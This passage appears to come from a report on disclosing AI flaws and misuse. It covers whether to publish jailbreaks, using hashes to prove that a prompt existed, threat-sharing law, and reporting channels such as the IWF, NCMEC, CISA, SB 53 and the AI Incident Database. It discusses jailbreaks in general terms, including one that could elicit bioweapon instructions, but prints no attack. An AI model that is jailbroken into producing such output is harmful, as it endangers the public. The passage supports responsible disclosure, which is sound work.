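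Glasswing shows that companies can find and fix flaws without sending every detail through an agency. But it is a poor model for hearing from volunteers because Anthropic chooses the participants. Outsiders still need a public address where they can send serious reports.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a stopgap keeps these protections in force only until 11 December 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035. If they expire, companies may be able to rely on contracts instead, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Negotiating a contract takes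 time, and lawyers may tell companies to hold back information until they have one.

### Whether to publish

The main argument for publishing is that private reports often get a slow response or none, as Shen and colleagues found with their jailbreaks and OpenSourceMalware found with ClawHub's malicious add-ons. Longpre told Stanford HAI that reports of flaws typically either get lost in a developer's inbox or become a public shaming on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

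Publication can also warn people who depend on the model. Someone chatting with an AI model can't install a patch as a software user can, but a business that has built a product on the model can respond, for example by adding its own filter or removing an agent's access to customer records.

The main objection to publishing a jailbreak is that attackers can use it too, and how much this matters depends on what the jailbreak unlocks. A prompt that produces only rude poems does little harm if it spreads, but one that produces instructions for a biological weapon could do great harm if a single capable person used it. A company's slow reply doesn't justify publishing a prompt that dangerous.

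For most jailbreaks, the finder can put pressure on the company without releasing the attack, by setting a deadline and then publishing the date of the report, the affected models, the success rate and the company's response. But readers can't check the claim, so the company can deny it or call it trivial. The argument over Amazon's report on Fable 5 lasted weeks, partly because hardly any outside experts could read it.

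A trusted tester could privately confirm that a jailbreak works. A researcher without such a contact could publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the prompt. Nobody can practically recover a long prompt from its hash, but if the researcher later releases the prompt, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This proves that the prompt existed when the hash was published, but not that the jailbreak worked, so the researcher should also keep records of the tests.

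Sightings need a different balance. Publishing the address of a fake bank website protects people immediately, and the finder can still withhold details that would show the criminals how they were traced. Before publishing someone's name, an investigator should have evidence strong enough to hold up if that person denies the claim, and should normally ask them for comment.

### Where to report misuse

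Someone who sees misuse should usually tell the company whose model the offender appears to have used, since it can search its records and close the account. The website, app store or payment company involved may be able to act sooner, as PayPal and Shopify did after Bellingcat contacted them. If it isn't clear which model the offender used, these companies may be the only useful place to start.

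Some kinds of misuse need to be reported through a specialist channel. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation accepts anonymous reports of child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, and works to have them removed. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children takes reports and passes them to the police. People should report the web address and not save or forward the image, because possessing it can be a crime even for someone trying to help.

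MeriTalk's *CISA Debuts New Vulnerability Reporting Form* describes a CISA form for reporting that attackers are exploiting a known software flaw. If CISA confirms the exploitation, it can add the flaw to its public list of flaws under attack. The form is a government channel for sightings, but it concerns the exploited flaw, and the attacker's use of AI is incidental. Wiley Rein's lawyers advise reporting attacks in progress through existing incident channels rather than Gold Eagle.

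SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents. The law defines these incidents narrowly, around catastrophic harm, stolen models and loss of control, so an ordinary AI-written scam wouldn't qualify.

Public incident databases accept a much wider range of cases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, whose founder, Sean McGregor, is another co-author of the Longpre proposals. Anyone can search the database or report harm involving AI, usually with a link to a news story or other published source. Editors, some of them volunteers, check whether the case fits the database's definition of an incident. If it does, they add the report to an existing entry or create a new one.

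This process makes the database more useful for finding patterns than for giving the first warning. Most entries begin with something already public, so the company involved may have known for weeks. But a laboratory employee who might dismiss one local story about a cloned voice would have more reason to investigate after finding a dozen similar entries from different countries. The database can't close an account or remove a website, so a victim who needs urgent help should contact the company or the police first.
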